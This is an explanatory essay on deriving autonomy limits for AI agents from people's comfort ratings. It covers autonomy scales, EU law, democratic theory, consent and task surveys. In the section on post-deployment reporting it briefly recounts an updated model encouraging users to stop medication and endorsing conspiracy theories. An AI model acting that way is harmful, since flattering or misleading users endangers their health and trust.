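# Setting autonomy limits for AI agents from public, worker and expert preferences

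## What an autonomy limit is and who sets it now

An autonomy limit is a rule that sets which actions an AI agent may take alone, which need a person's approval, and which it may not take at all. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as email, a browser or a payment account. The companies that build agents, the firms that deploy them and the people who use them now set most of these limits, and the law adds a few. One proposal is to ask people how much autonomy they are comfortable with an agent having for each task, and to derive the limits from their answers. Those people might be members of the public, workers whose tasks an agent would take over, or experts.

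An agent differs from a chatbot because it works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting, repeated until the agent finishes or needs a person's input. In its example, Anthropic's model Claude processes photographed receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, categorises the expense and submits it. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again. No script specifies that step. A programmer can check a fixed script line by line before it runs, but when a system picks its own next step, someone has to decide beforehand what kinds of step it may take.

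Anthropic divides an agent into a model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails the model works under), tools, and an environment (the files, websites and systems it can reach). A limit can be set in any of these, and where it is set affects how reliably it holds. An agent without a payment tool cannot pay anyone. If an agent has the tool and is told to ask before using it, the limit depends on the model following that instruction, unless the surrounding software also blocks the payment until the user agrees.

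A personal agent with access to its user's calendar, bank account, pharmacy login and messages can reschedule an appointment, pay a bill, refill a prescription and message another person. Its user might let it move a dental check-up without asking, require it to ask before paying, and forbid it from ever writing to her employer. The four actions carry different risks. She can usually move an appointment back, but she may be unable to recover a payment to a fraudster, and a missed or mistaken refill can affect her health. A message reaches a third party, meaning a person whom the agent's action affects but who neither uses nor deploys the agent. Each action also covers a wide range of cases. Paying a bill, for example, includes paying both the usual electricity bill and a first invoice from an unknown sender.

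### Scales of autonomy

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and machines long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and laid out ten levels of automation as design options. At the lowest level a person does everything, and at the highest the machine does the whole task without direction. The levels in between include arrangements such as a machine that proposes an action and waits for approval. Sheridan and Verplank thought fully autonomous machines were out of reach for one-of-a-kind undersea jobs, and favoured adding modest computer aid while people kept the higher-level planning.

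Sheridan later argued that a single ladder does not capture differences between the stages of a task. In 2000, he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens separated four stages that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the bill, these are finding the invoice, comparing it with last month's, deciding to pay and moving the money. Someone might delegate the finding and comparing but handle the payment herself, and one number for "paying bills" would not show that.

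*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines five levels by the user's role. In the prescription example, an operator does the planning and the agent helps on request, perhaps by filling in the pharmacy's form once she has opened it. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over any step. A consultant gives preferences and direction, such as which pharmacy to use, but no longer does the work herself. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a missing password, or a consequential step that needs her sign-off. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

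These roles describe a whole working arrangement, while an autonomy limit applies to an action. For example, a personal agent's user could be an observer for calendar changes and an operator for messages.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. To show the separation, they describe how an agent with the same model, tools and environment would handle one request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) at each level of autonomy. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action.

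Consulting people about autonomy limits makes sense only if autonomy can be set separately from capability. The two are less separate than the definition suggests, because an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions has to recognise which actions are consequential. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists this as an open problem. A rule like "ask before any payment" relies much less on the agent's judgement than "ask before anything serious", since software can detect a payment. But it is also cruder, and will interrupt the user even for a two-dollar parking fee.

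### Who decides at present

Developers set autonomy limits first, through training and through settings, which include defaults that users can change and ceilings they cannot raise. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing over making assumptions. It has also added a Plan Mode to its coding product, which lets the user review, edit and approve a whole plan before anything happens. It added this mode because a task with dozens of actions produces dozens of approval prompts, which users sometimes tune out.

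A firm that deploys an agent adds its own rules. Anthropic gives the example of a harness with instructions for Claude to flag any expense over $100, or never to submit expenses without confirmation. The firm also chooses which tools and systems the agent can access, and that choice may constrain the agent more than any instruction.

Users then set permissions. In Claude's apps they can mark each action as always allowed, needing approval, or blocked, which closely match the three forms of limit. For example, a user can let Claude read her calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. The person who receives the invitation has no such setting. All the product controls described here belong to people who build, deploy or use the agent, so third parties have to rely on those people to take care.

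European law does protect people outside that circle, but it covers less of an agent's ordinary work than one might expect. The human oversight rule in the AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, applies only to high-risk systems, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures in proportion to the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and stop it.

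This duty requires that control be possible, but mostly leaves open which actions need approval. The exception is remote biometric identification, where the deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. That requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

Article 14 also does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the high-risk obligations (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for systems tied to regulated products under Annex I.

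It is less clear whether the personal agent would count as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose matches none of the uses listed there, and moving dental appointments is not listed. But under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk uses become part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude them. A company that advertises its agent for almost any task could therefore make it high-risk. The guidelines are a draft and are not binding. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone running the agent at home would have no deployer's duties and would depend on the provider for protection.

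The other relevant rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, is already in force. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR* lists exceptions for when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still offer at least human intervention and a chance for the person to state their view and contest the decision. The right depends on how the decision affects a person, whatever the task. Few of the things the personal agent does for its own user seem to be decisions of this sort, but a health insurer's system that refused to cover her prescription, with no human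 involved, might well be making one.

*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case in which four drivers challenged Uber's deactivation of their accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard the drivers' side, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. If the same standard applied to AI agents, a person's approval would count only if they had enough information and authority to refuse.

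Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package separate from the changes to the AI Act. An April 2026 note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, describes a compromise text that keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions but adds that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. Researchers for the European Trade Union Institute, whose study Turki describes, argue that a change of this kind would have strengthened Uber's position. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (October 2026) that the member states had agreed their position and that talks could start once the European Parliament settled its own. The change is not law, and Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November.

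### Deriving a limit from ratings

The proposal to start from people's preferences has four steps: collect ratings, combine them, convert the result into a rule, then enforce the rule and revise it.

Collecting means asking a chosen group about each task. The answers are comfort ratings, graded replies about how much of a task, or how much authority over it, a person would give to an AI. Combining turns these replies into one result per task or per group. Conversion means deciding what that result allows the agent to do. This requires a rule that the ratings don't supply, and the same ratings can produce different limits under different rules. In an invented example, 100 people are asked whether an agent may pay a bill. Sixty would let it pay alone, 30 would want it to ask first, and 10 would forbid it to pay at all. If the median answer decides, the agent may pay alone. If a limit needs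 the acceptance of three people in four, the agent must ask first, because only 60 accept payment without asking but 90 accept payment with approval. If any objection is enough to rule out an action, the agent may never pay.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues suggest enforcing limits through autonomy certificates. A government agency, a nonprofit or a company would issue the certificate, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher, and the certifying body would run its own tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, so the developer would have to renew it. Renewal would be a natural time to revise the limit, because people who accepted an agent that pays existing bills may not accept one that can also open a line of credit.

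The test that Feng and colleagues sketch for measuring autonomy fits this purpose less well. The agent first attempts its tasks alone, and if it reaches a set success rate, it counts as fully autonomous. If it falls short, a user becomes more and more involved until it succeeds, and the amount of involvement determines its level. The rating therefore depends partly on the agent's capability. A clumsy agent that never consults anyone would fail the first round and miss the highest rating, even though it would still act unsupervised when deployed. Enforcing a limit requires knowing what the agent does without asking, including what it does badly.

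### What a rating may express

All four steps assume that a comfort rating reflects a view about the limit, but it may reflect something else. Four people could all say that an agent should pay their bills alone, each for a different reason. The first hates paying bills and would give the job to anybody. The second trusts the agent after using one for a year without a mistake. The third believes that a fixed monthly payment needs no human judgement. The fourth thinks that people are entitled to let software spend their own money.

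If the developer switches to a less reliable model, the person who answered from trust has a reason to change her mind, while the one who hates paying bills still hates it as much as before. The answers also call for different evidence. Testing can show whether trust is deserved, usually better than a survey can. People who know a task are the ones to ask what it needs, and some surveys ask about this directly, including those that use the Human Agency Scale, which grades how much human involvement a task calls for. Only the view about permissibility is already a view about where a limit should lie, and even that may be mistaken or may ignore the people affected.

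One person can hold all of these attitudes at once, and they can conflict. Someone writing to a bereaved friend may dread the task, believe the agent would find better words, and still think it wrong to let the agent send the message. If a survey asks only how comfortable she is, she has to choose which attitude to report, and analysts cannot tell which one she chose.

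## Why people's comfort might, or might not, justify a limit

Even if a survey solved that problem, and every comfort rating reflected a view about where the limit should be, someone would still have to explain why those views should bind anybody. If 70 out of 100 people think an agent must ask before it pays a bill, a developer needs a moral argument to make that a rule for the other 30. The possible arguments come mostly from democratic theory and philosophical work on welfare, and most of them are older than AI agents.

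### The case for a say

The all-affected principle in political theory holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. It descends from a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law that all must approve what touches all. According to *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024), the political scientist Robert Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he almost immediately saw how many people it could include. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them.

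The people affected by an autonomy limit depend on the action it covers. Letting a personal agent reschedule dental appointments without approval affects its user and the dental practice, while letting it send messages without approval affects everyone who receives them. Surveying only the people affected would seem to require a new group of respondents for every action.

The philosopher Robert Goodin avoids this by reading the principle very widely. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011) restates his 2007 position that the people who decide should include everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. A narrower reading is circular, because nobody can tell whom a decision affects until someone has made it. Goodin accepts that on his reading almost everyone in the world should have a vote on almost everything. He thinks the extra voters do no harm, because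 if people vote on their interests, those with none at stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out.

That reassurance is less convincing for comfort surveys. Goodin accepts that it is a concern if unaffected people's votes favour one side, and a person who will never use an agent may still dislike the technology and give every task a lower rating. Random answers also matter when a limit depends on a large majority. For example, if 80 of 100 affected people accept an action and 100 unaffected people split evenly, including both groups reduces support from 80 to 65 per cent.

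*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but concludes that the principle then cannot do its original job of fixing who belongs in a decision-making group. It also doubts that everyone should have an equal say, because if interests give people the right to take part, and some have far more at stake than others, equality needs a separate argument. Fung and Gray describe a version in which influence grows with the stake, and find it already at work in parent–teacher associations, which admit a school's parents and teachers but not the whole neighbourhood. An opinion poll that weights all respondents equally ignores these differences in stake, so a woman whose agent controls her bank account counts the same as someone who might one day receive an invitation from it.

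The principle also has to apply to companies, since they set most autonomy limits. Goodin's version concerns governments, but most of the other contributors to Fung and Gray's volume extend it to companies, charities or even individuals. They also recognise forms of influence other than voting, such as a right to speak, a union that bargains for its members, or a duty on the decision-maker to review how a choice affects people. A company that surveys people and then decides however it likes gives them less influence than any of these.

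A more practical reason to ask people is that, as Goodin observes, we usually treat them as the best judges of their own interests and appoint guardians only in cases such as underage heirs. The agent's user knows whether a late refill would mean a mild headache or a night in hospital, which a product manager does not. But the user has no special knowledge of how often the agent will forget a refill. Her comfort rating combines her judgements of how bad a late refill would be and how likely it is, and her knowledge of her own interests is a reason to trust only the first.

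The remaining argument is about consent. Developers now choose both the ceilings and the defaults, and many users will never open the settings. A developer can reply that its customers agreed by signing up, but Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, hold political consent to a higher standard. They require that the rules by which people hand over power be evident to everyone, and that everyone be able to see that they are. If a user has never seen a list of what her agent may do without asking, her consent falls well short of that standard, and the people the agent writes to never signed up for anything. This shows only that limits set by developers alone lack consent, not that a survey supplies it, because a thousand strangers cannot consent on a user's behalf either.

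### What a preference is worth

Even a strong desire may give other people little reason to satisfy it. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) asked how to compare a policy's effects on different people. He called a standard of comparison subjective if it relies only on those people's own preferences, and objective otherwise. He argued that subjective standards give results that conflict with ordinary judgements of urgency. In his example, a man would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but his claim to others' help with the monument is weaker than a claim to help with getting enough to eat.

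Comfort ratings on a five-point scale measure how strongly people feel, but not how much they stand to lose. One user may hate writing messages so much that she cares intensely about her agent's freedom to write them, while another may be only mildly concerned about having to approve each refill of a drug that keeps him alive.

Scanlon conceded that the reasons for using objective standards seemed inconclusive and possibly circular. If people's preferences do not determine what is urgent, someone else has to decide, and that person also needs the authority to do so. In small matters, a preference may be reason enough. A user who would rather not hear about every rescheduled check-up owes no further explanation if nobody else minds.

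Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, apply a related objection to AI. They imagine a survey asking users whether they would personally enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, but their enjoyment does not settle whether the model would be acceptable once legal and moral considerations count. Answers to a question about comfort are easy to misread in the same way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat reported preferences as information about what matters, but argue that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role. On their account, a good assistant avoids carrying a preference over from one setting to another without good reason, leaves hard choices to the person, and may refuse to harm others. Such an assistant would probably check a first invoice from an unknown sender, even for an employer who had complained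 about interruptions.

People would still have a say in the standards, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate them. They also suggest training assistants on human judgements of ideal assistance, so the survey question would become "what should an assistant do here?" They accept that matching preferences can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people know how to trade cost against quality. Paying a familiar electricity bill looks like one of those tasks. So they object mostly to treating people's answers as the goal, and much less to asking the question.

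Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers should commit to a minimum standard that no amount of public preference can override. An AI system should pursue competence within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They argue that majorities often prefer things that violate this standard. In the World Values Survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable. About nine in ten in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. The bribery answers support their case better, since a person who hates favouritism could also report that it is common. Kazeev and Phan regard such attitudes as sensible adaptations to bad institutions, but fear that an AI system that acted on them would entrench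 those institutions. For example, a personal agent that approached its user's cousin in the ministry about an unadvertised job might get high comfort ratings while entrenching the use of connections.

A defender of public input can accept much of this. Goodin argues that any reason to count votes is also a reason not to let people vote for genocide, so democracy itself limits what a majority may decide. He adds that some decisions need more than a simple majority, partly to protect entrenched minorities. Similarly, people could rate some of an agent's powers while others were left off the questionnaire.

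The floor also gives less guidance on autonomy than on conduct. An agent that pays the electricity bill without asking is no less honest or lawful than one that asks first. Kazeev and Phan themselves leave a wide range of choices to people's differing values, wherever no external benchmark shows that one side is right, and they want affected communities to be able to challenge the floor. Their objection matters more when a limit protects a minority from a decision that most people will never face. Most respondents might be comfortable with a landlord's AI agent rejecting applicants on its own, because no landlord has ever rejected them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the same danger in training data, saying that if most annotators do not notice some form of discrimination, a model that learns from them will almost certainly cause harm.

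People may also fit their preferences to what they think they can get. Revel and Pénigaud, citing the social theorist Jon Elster, note that the options people perceive can shape the preferences they express. A call-centre worker whose employer has already installed agents may call herself comfortable because discomfort would change nothing. A housebound man with nobody to collect his medicine may welcome an agent that regularly gets the order wrong. If developers loosened limits because of such answers, agents would become harder to avoid, and the next survey might find people even more comfortable.

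Discarding these answers would be a mistake too. The housebound man may be right that a poor agent beats no help at all, and his answer reveals a need that a better pharmacy service might meet. People also change their minds for good reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate changes that come from learning from those that come from an oppressive or addictive environment, but admit that there is no obvious way to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Researchers can at least describe realistic alternatives in a survey, including going without the agent, and repeat the question when the alternatives change. Answers can also depend on who will see them. Revel and Pénigaud note that secret and public ballots can produce different results, and the call-centre worker may give her union and her manager different answers.

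### My bill and other people's agents

Answers to a question such as "should agents be allowed to pay bills without asking?" can mix two kinds of preference that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). As BLTC Research's *Preference* explains, a personal preference is about what I do or get, while an external preference is about what other people do or get. Dworkin argued that equal respect for individuals requires counting their personal preferences and ignoring their external ones, because otherwise some people's preferences would count twice.

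The bill shows how double counting could happen. Suppose 60 of 100 users want their agents to ask before paying and 40 do not. If each user sets the limit for their own account, all 100 get what they want. If the 60 also vote to impose a ceiling on everyone, the 40 lose the setting they wanted and the 60 gain nothing in their own accounts. The majority's preference has then counted twice, first over its own money and again over everyone else's. On Dworkin's reasoning, a general dislike of letting software spend money cannot justify that ceiling.

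A ceiling could still be justified on other grounds. If banks refund fraud victims and recover the cost through fees, a user's neighbour pays a little for her agent's mistakes. His wish for tighter limits then concerns his own money, so it should count, though perhaps not for much.

The other three actions are harder to classify than they first appear. Moving a dental check-up is mostly the user's own affair, but a receptionist who deals with fifty requests a day from agents has a personal preference about how they behave. Refilling a prescription is the user's affair if the medicine is hers, and much less so if she is ordering it for her elderly father. The result for sending a message is almost the opposite of the result for the bill. When a survey asks a man whether other people's agents may write to him unsupervised, his preference is personal because he will get the messages, whereas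 his opinion on whether they may write to somebody else is external. Analysts therefore need to ask whose life an answer is about, because the wording of a question is a poor guide to which kind of preference it collects.

Sometimes they will be unable to tell the two kinds of preference apart. Dworkin acknowledged that the two can be inextricably tied, as when a bigot's wish to avoid certain people depends on contempt for them. Similarly, a man might refuse messages from agents because he thinks people who use them are lazy. His single rating would combine a real interest in what reaches his inbox with a view about how others should live.

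Ignoring external preferences also has a drawback. Someone with no job to lose may believe that no AI agent should dismiss a worker unless a person has reviewed the case. Dworkin's test would not count that belief, even though it may well be correct. But Dworkin protected individuals through rights, which do not depend on how many people support them. The outsider's belief can therefore still be an argument for giving workers a right to review, however few people share it.

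### Costs that fall on someone else

A person who accepts a risk can give up her own right to complain about it, but not anyone else's. A user may decide that she would rather pay the occasional late fee than approve every payment, and she then has little to complain about if the agent pays a bill late. But she cannot accept a risk for her sister, whose medical news is in the message history the agent can read. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that an agent with access to phone conversations and social media could publish intimate information without the consent of the people involved. Even if every user gave the agent the highest comfort rating, the people they talk to would still not have agreed.

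One remedy is a veto. In the copyright example, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might be able to block copying that most users would enjoy. They appeal to Scanlon's later theory, contractualism, under which acceptable principles are those that nobody could reasonably reject.

Giving a veto to everyone whom an agent affects would go too far, though. The receptionist could then stop all automated rescheduling because she found it tiresome, and people impose small inconveniences on one another all day without asking. Fung and Gray report that some versions of the all-affected principle avoid this problem by counting only important or fundamental interests. Comparing the agent with its user acting alone also helps. A user may invite a friend to dinner without prior permission, and an agent that sends the same invitation for her changes very little. It changes more if it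 sends hundreds of invitations, reveals something the friend told her in confidence, or lets the friend believe that she wrote the message.

Third parties are also hard to survey, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. Goodin faces a similar problem with future generations, who are affected by today's laws but cannot vote. He concludes that protecting them is a democratic duty, which a majority may not drop at will. He considers guardians as an alternative, but a guardian must know the other person's interests and be willing to act on them, and both are less likely the more distant that person is. The user might be a fair guardian for her sister and a bad one for the plumber whose invoice she is disputing. By the same reasoning, strangers need fixed protections. One would be a ban on sharing other people's health information without their agreement, which would apply however comfortable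 users were.

### Limits from risk alone

Mitchell and colleagues argue for a limit based on the risks of autonomy rather than on people's comfort. They collected statements about what agents are and do from research papers, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and drew from them a list of values such as safety, privacy, efficiency and trust. They then examined how each value is affected as an agent gains control. Some risks are present at every level of autonomy because they come from the underlying model. For values such as efficiency and assistiveness, more autonomy brings both benefits and dangers. For safety, privacy and security, they found that the risk only grows. They saw no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and concluded that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

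They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people found the error only by checking one warning system against another. The case for that check does not depend on whether the public would feel comfortable without it.

The evidence consists of reasoned judgements about values and includes no measurements of how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy. The effect of a limit also depends on exactly where the line is drawn. Mitchell and colleagues call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. Coding agents now routinely write and run new code, so whether they qualify depends almost entirely on what counts as a constraint. An agent that pays bills with a fixed set of tools and never consults its user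 is only a "multi-step agent" on this scale, one level below full autonomy, so a ban on full autonomy in Mitchell's sense would not cover it. The same agent could be at the very top of the scale by Feng and colleagues, which grades user involvement.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that fully autonomous systems could help scientists understand intelligence, counteract human error, or help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. They answer that people should keep some control of even the most capable systems. But the semi-autonomous agents they prefer could still have many different limits, from asking for approval at every step to reporting once a week. Choosing among them means deciding how much risk to accept for how much help. Risk analysis can inform that choice, but the person who bears the risk and receives the help has a fair claim to take part in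 it.

### The power to object later

The arguments so far concern a decision made before an agent runs. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that such a decision covers only half of what democracy requires. They hold that consent of the governed has to continue for as long as a government holds power, and that citizens must be able to withdraw it. They say most research on democratic AI asks the public to help design a system but rarely considers how people might engage with it once it is in use.

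One proposed mechanism has three parts. People who have dealt with a particular AI system report what went wrong. An administrator combines the reports over time and looks for patterns. Certain patterns lead to action, such as an investigation or the withdrawal of an update. The administrator might be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body. A developer can fix the system but may ignore the reports. An outside body would have to pressure the developer to change the software.

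User reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to ask about. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users soon complained that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts helped by showing how widespread the problem was, and that it was lucky the problem was of a kind that spreads online.

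Dai and colleagues find better models in medicine. Doctors noticed heart muscle inflammation in some patients after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of reports to the US vaccine database suggested that the raised risk was limited to younger men. By contrast, the US consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the company concerned, and Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the complaints taken together.

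For autonomy limits, one advantage of the mechanism is that non-users can take part. The administrator decides whose reports to accept, and Dai and colleagues mention patients and users' relatives as possible reporters. But people can report an agent only if they know it was involved, so someone who receives a message that appears to come from a friend may never complain. A report also can't undo a transfer to a fraudster. The more permanent the damage, the more important it is to set limits beforehand. Being able to file reports is also not enough to let people withdraw consent unless the administrator has committed to act on them, which is why Dai and colleagues make action part of the definition.

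### Four uses for the ratings

Under these arguments, how much authority comfort ratings should have depends on how a developer or regulator uses them. The ratings could set an upper limit on autonomy, set a default, decide between options that other considerations leave open, or serve as evidence of harms that the designers missed. Each use places different requirements on the people who answer and on the organisation that asks them.

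| Use of the ratings | Who has to answer | What they need to know | How stable the answers must be | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding ceiling | Everyone with an important interest at stake, including third parties | What the agent can do, how often it fails and who bears the loss | Much the same under different wordings and months later | Software enforces the ceiling, and people can reopen it |
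| Adjustable default | People like those who will start with the setting | What the setting allows | Steady enough that most users would keep the setting | Users can find the setting and change it |
| Tie-breaker | People who will live with the result | How the options differ | The same option wins under fair rewording | The decision-maker agrees beforehand to follow the result |
| Evidence of missed harms | Anyone who may have suffered or seen a harm | What happened to them | A single answer can matter | Someone investigates and replies |

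A ceiling must meet the most demanding conditions because it overrides people who disagree. It also needs a justification beyond the ratings, usually harm to others, since a ceiling on what people do with their own money would otherwise enforce external preferences. Revel and Pénigaud oppose giving binding force to summaries of public opinion that AI systems produce. They compare such summaries to a compass, which helps a group find its way without prescribing the route. They object partly because nobody can see how a language model turns opinions into a result, a problem that a simple count of ratings doesn't have. But they also argue that there is no pre-existing collective will to measure, because defensible ways of counting can produce different winners from the same ballots, as happened with the invented ratings for paying a bill.

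Setting a default requires less evidence about people's preferences than setting a fixed limit, because a user who dislikes the default can change it. If an agent asks before every payment by default, a user who finds this tedious loses a few minutes. But being able to change a setting helps her little if she cannot find it, and it does not help the people her agent writes to. A default for messages therefore has to stay within whatever protections third parties have.

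People's comfort can break a tie between two limits only if someone has shown that the limits are otherwise equal. Suppose safety testing finds that approving refills one at a time prevents as many errors as approving a weekly list, nobody else is affected, and the law permits both. Then users' preference for the list is a good reason to choose it. If testing had found that the list let more errors through, that preference would conflict with safety, and the developer would need to justify following it anyway.

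Ratings can be evidence of missed harms even if they do not represent anybody. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the all-affected principle as a "democratic tripwire", which prompts an investigation when a decision hurts people who have no influence over it. An unexpectedly low rating could also prompt an investigation. If most people are happy for an agent to move appointments but carers are not, a developer should find out why before deciding anything. The reason may be that the people the carers look after become distressed when a familiar visit is moved.

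A rating collected for one use may not be valid for another. Suppose a company asks its customers how they want the agent to handle their bills, and sets its default accordingly. A year later, it presents the same figures to a regulator as public support for ending approval prompts on payments. The customers answered a question about their own accounts and a setting they could change. The company didn't ask them about other people's losses, or survey the people who would bear those losses.

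## Surveys that grade comfort task by task

Readers of published surveys can easily make the same mistake as that company, because questions that sound alike can measure different things. Researchers have asked people how much of a task they want an AI to do, how much human help it would need, how large a role it should play, and whether they would let it act with nobody checking. Each question produces a figure for every task, but an autonomy limit has to specify what an agent may do without asking, and few of the questions cover that.

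### A hundred tasks in 2019

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, collected 100 tasks from academic research, news coverage of AI, well-known occupations and everyday life. The tasks ranged from diagnosing cancer to reading a child a bedtime story. Lubars and Tan expected four factors to explain how much of a task people would hand over: their motivation to do it themselves, its difficulty, its risk, and their trust in the AI. Respondents rated how far they agreed with several statements for each factor. The statements for risk were that someone must answer for mistakes, that an unpredictable situation was likely to make the task fail, and that failure would do serious harm.

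Respondents then chose one of four levels of delegation: the person works alone, the person leads and the AI assists, the AI leads but asks for suggestions or confirmation when appropriate, or the AI decides and acts with no human involvement. Half of them imagined doing the task themselves and answered the question "what level of AI/machine assistance would you prefer?" The other half imagined asking someone else to do it. Lubars and Tan call that version the expert survey, but the respondents to both versions were ordinary users of Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online jobs.

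The most popular answer in both versions was that the person should lead and the AI assist. Few people chose full automation, and when Lubars and Tan averaged the answers for each of the 100 tasks, no average rounded to it. This is partly an effect of averaging, because each task had only about five answers, and at least three of five people had to choose full automation for the average to round to it.

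Scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3.0 on the four-point scale, the level at which an AI leads but asks. Reading bedtime stories averaged 1.8, although respondents thought it less risky, and they were much keener to do it themselves than to schedule the meeting. A developer who turned these averages directly into limits would therefore restrict story reading more tightly than meeting scheduling, for reasons unrelated to safety.

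Across all the tasks, trust was the best predictor of whether people wanted to delegate. The correlation between trusting the AI to do a task reliably and wanting to delegate it was 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else (1 would be a perfect correlation). The correlations with risk were weak, and were not statistically significant after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests they ran. If people's preferences follow trust more closely than potential harm, autonomy limits based on them may be too loose for tasks where a trusted agent can do a lot of damage.

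Respondents also disagreed with one another. Lubars and Tan measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.174 when people imagined asking someone else to do the task and 0.063 when they imagined doing it themselves. Two of the most contentious tasks were cleaning your house and breaking up with your partner.

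### What workers want automated

Most people have never diagnosed cancer, so their views on delegating it to AI are partly guesses. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, instead asked workers about tasks from their own jobs. They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, and used a language model to pick out tasks that a person can do on a computer. Between January and May 2025 they recruited workers through LinkedIn and two online platforms for paid work, Prolific and Upwork. Their database, WORKBank, has answers from 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. The mix of industries resembles that of the US workforce, though the workers are somewhat younger.

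Each session began with a short spoken interview about the person's work and views on AI. Workers then confirmed which tasks they knew, and considered how much they enjoyed each one and whether automating it might threaten their job. After that, they answered the main question, "If an AI system can do this task for you completely ...", on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

Shao and colleagues count an average answer above 3 as a positive attitude to automation, and 46.1 per cent of tasks met that threshold. It is a low threshold, since 3 means "moderately". Only 7.1 per cent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6.2 per cent averaged 2 or less, so workers as a group rarely wanted to hand over a task entirely or keep AI out of it. The most common reason for a rating of 3 or higher, cited in 69 per cent of cases, was that automation would free time for more valuable work. In the arts,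 design and media, only 17.1 per cent of tasks had a positive average. Several people in those jobs were happy for AI to organise their work but did not want it to create anything.

Workers tended to want less automation for tasks they enjoyed and for tasks whose automation might eliminate their job. Neither reason helps much in deciding how closely someone should supervise an agent. A bookkeeper who fears losing her job gains little from having to approve all the invoices an agent processes if her employer needs only half as many bookkeepers to approve them.

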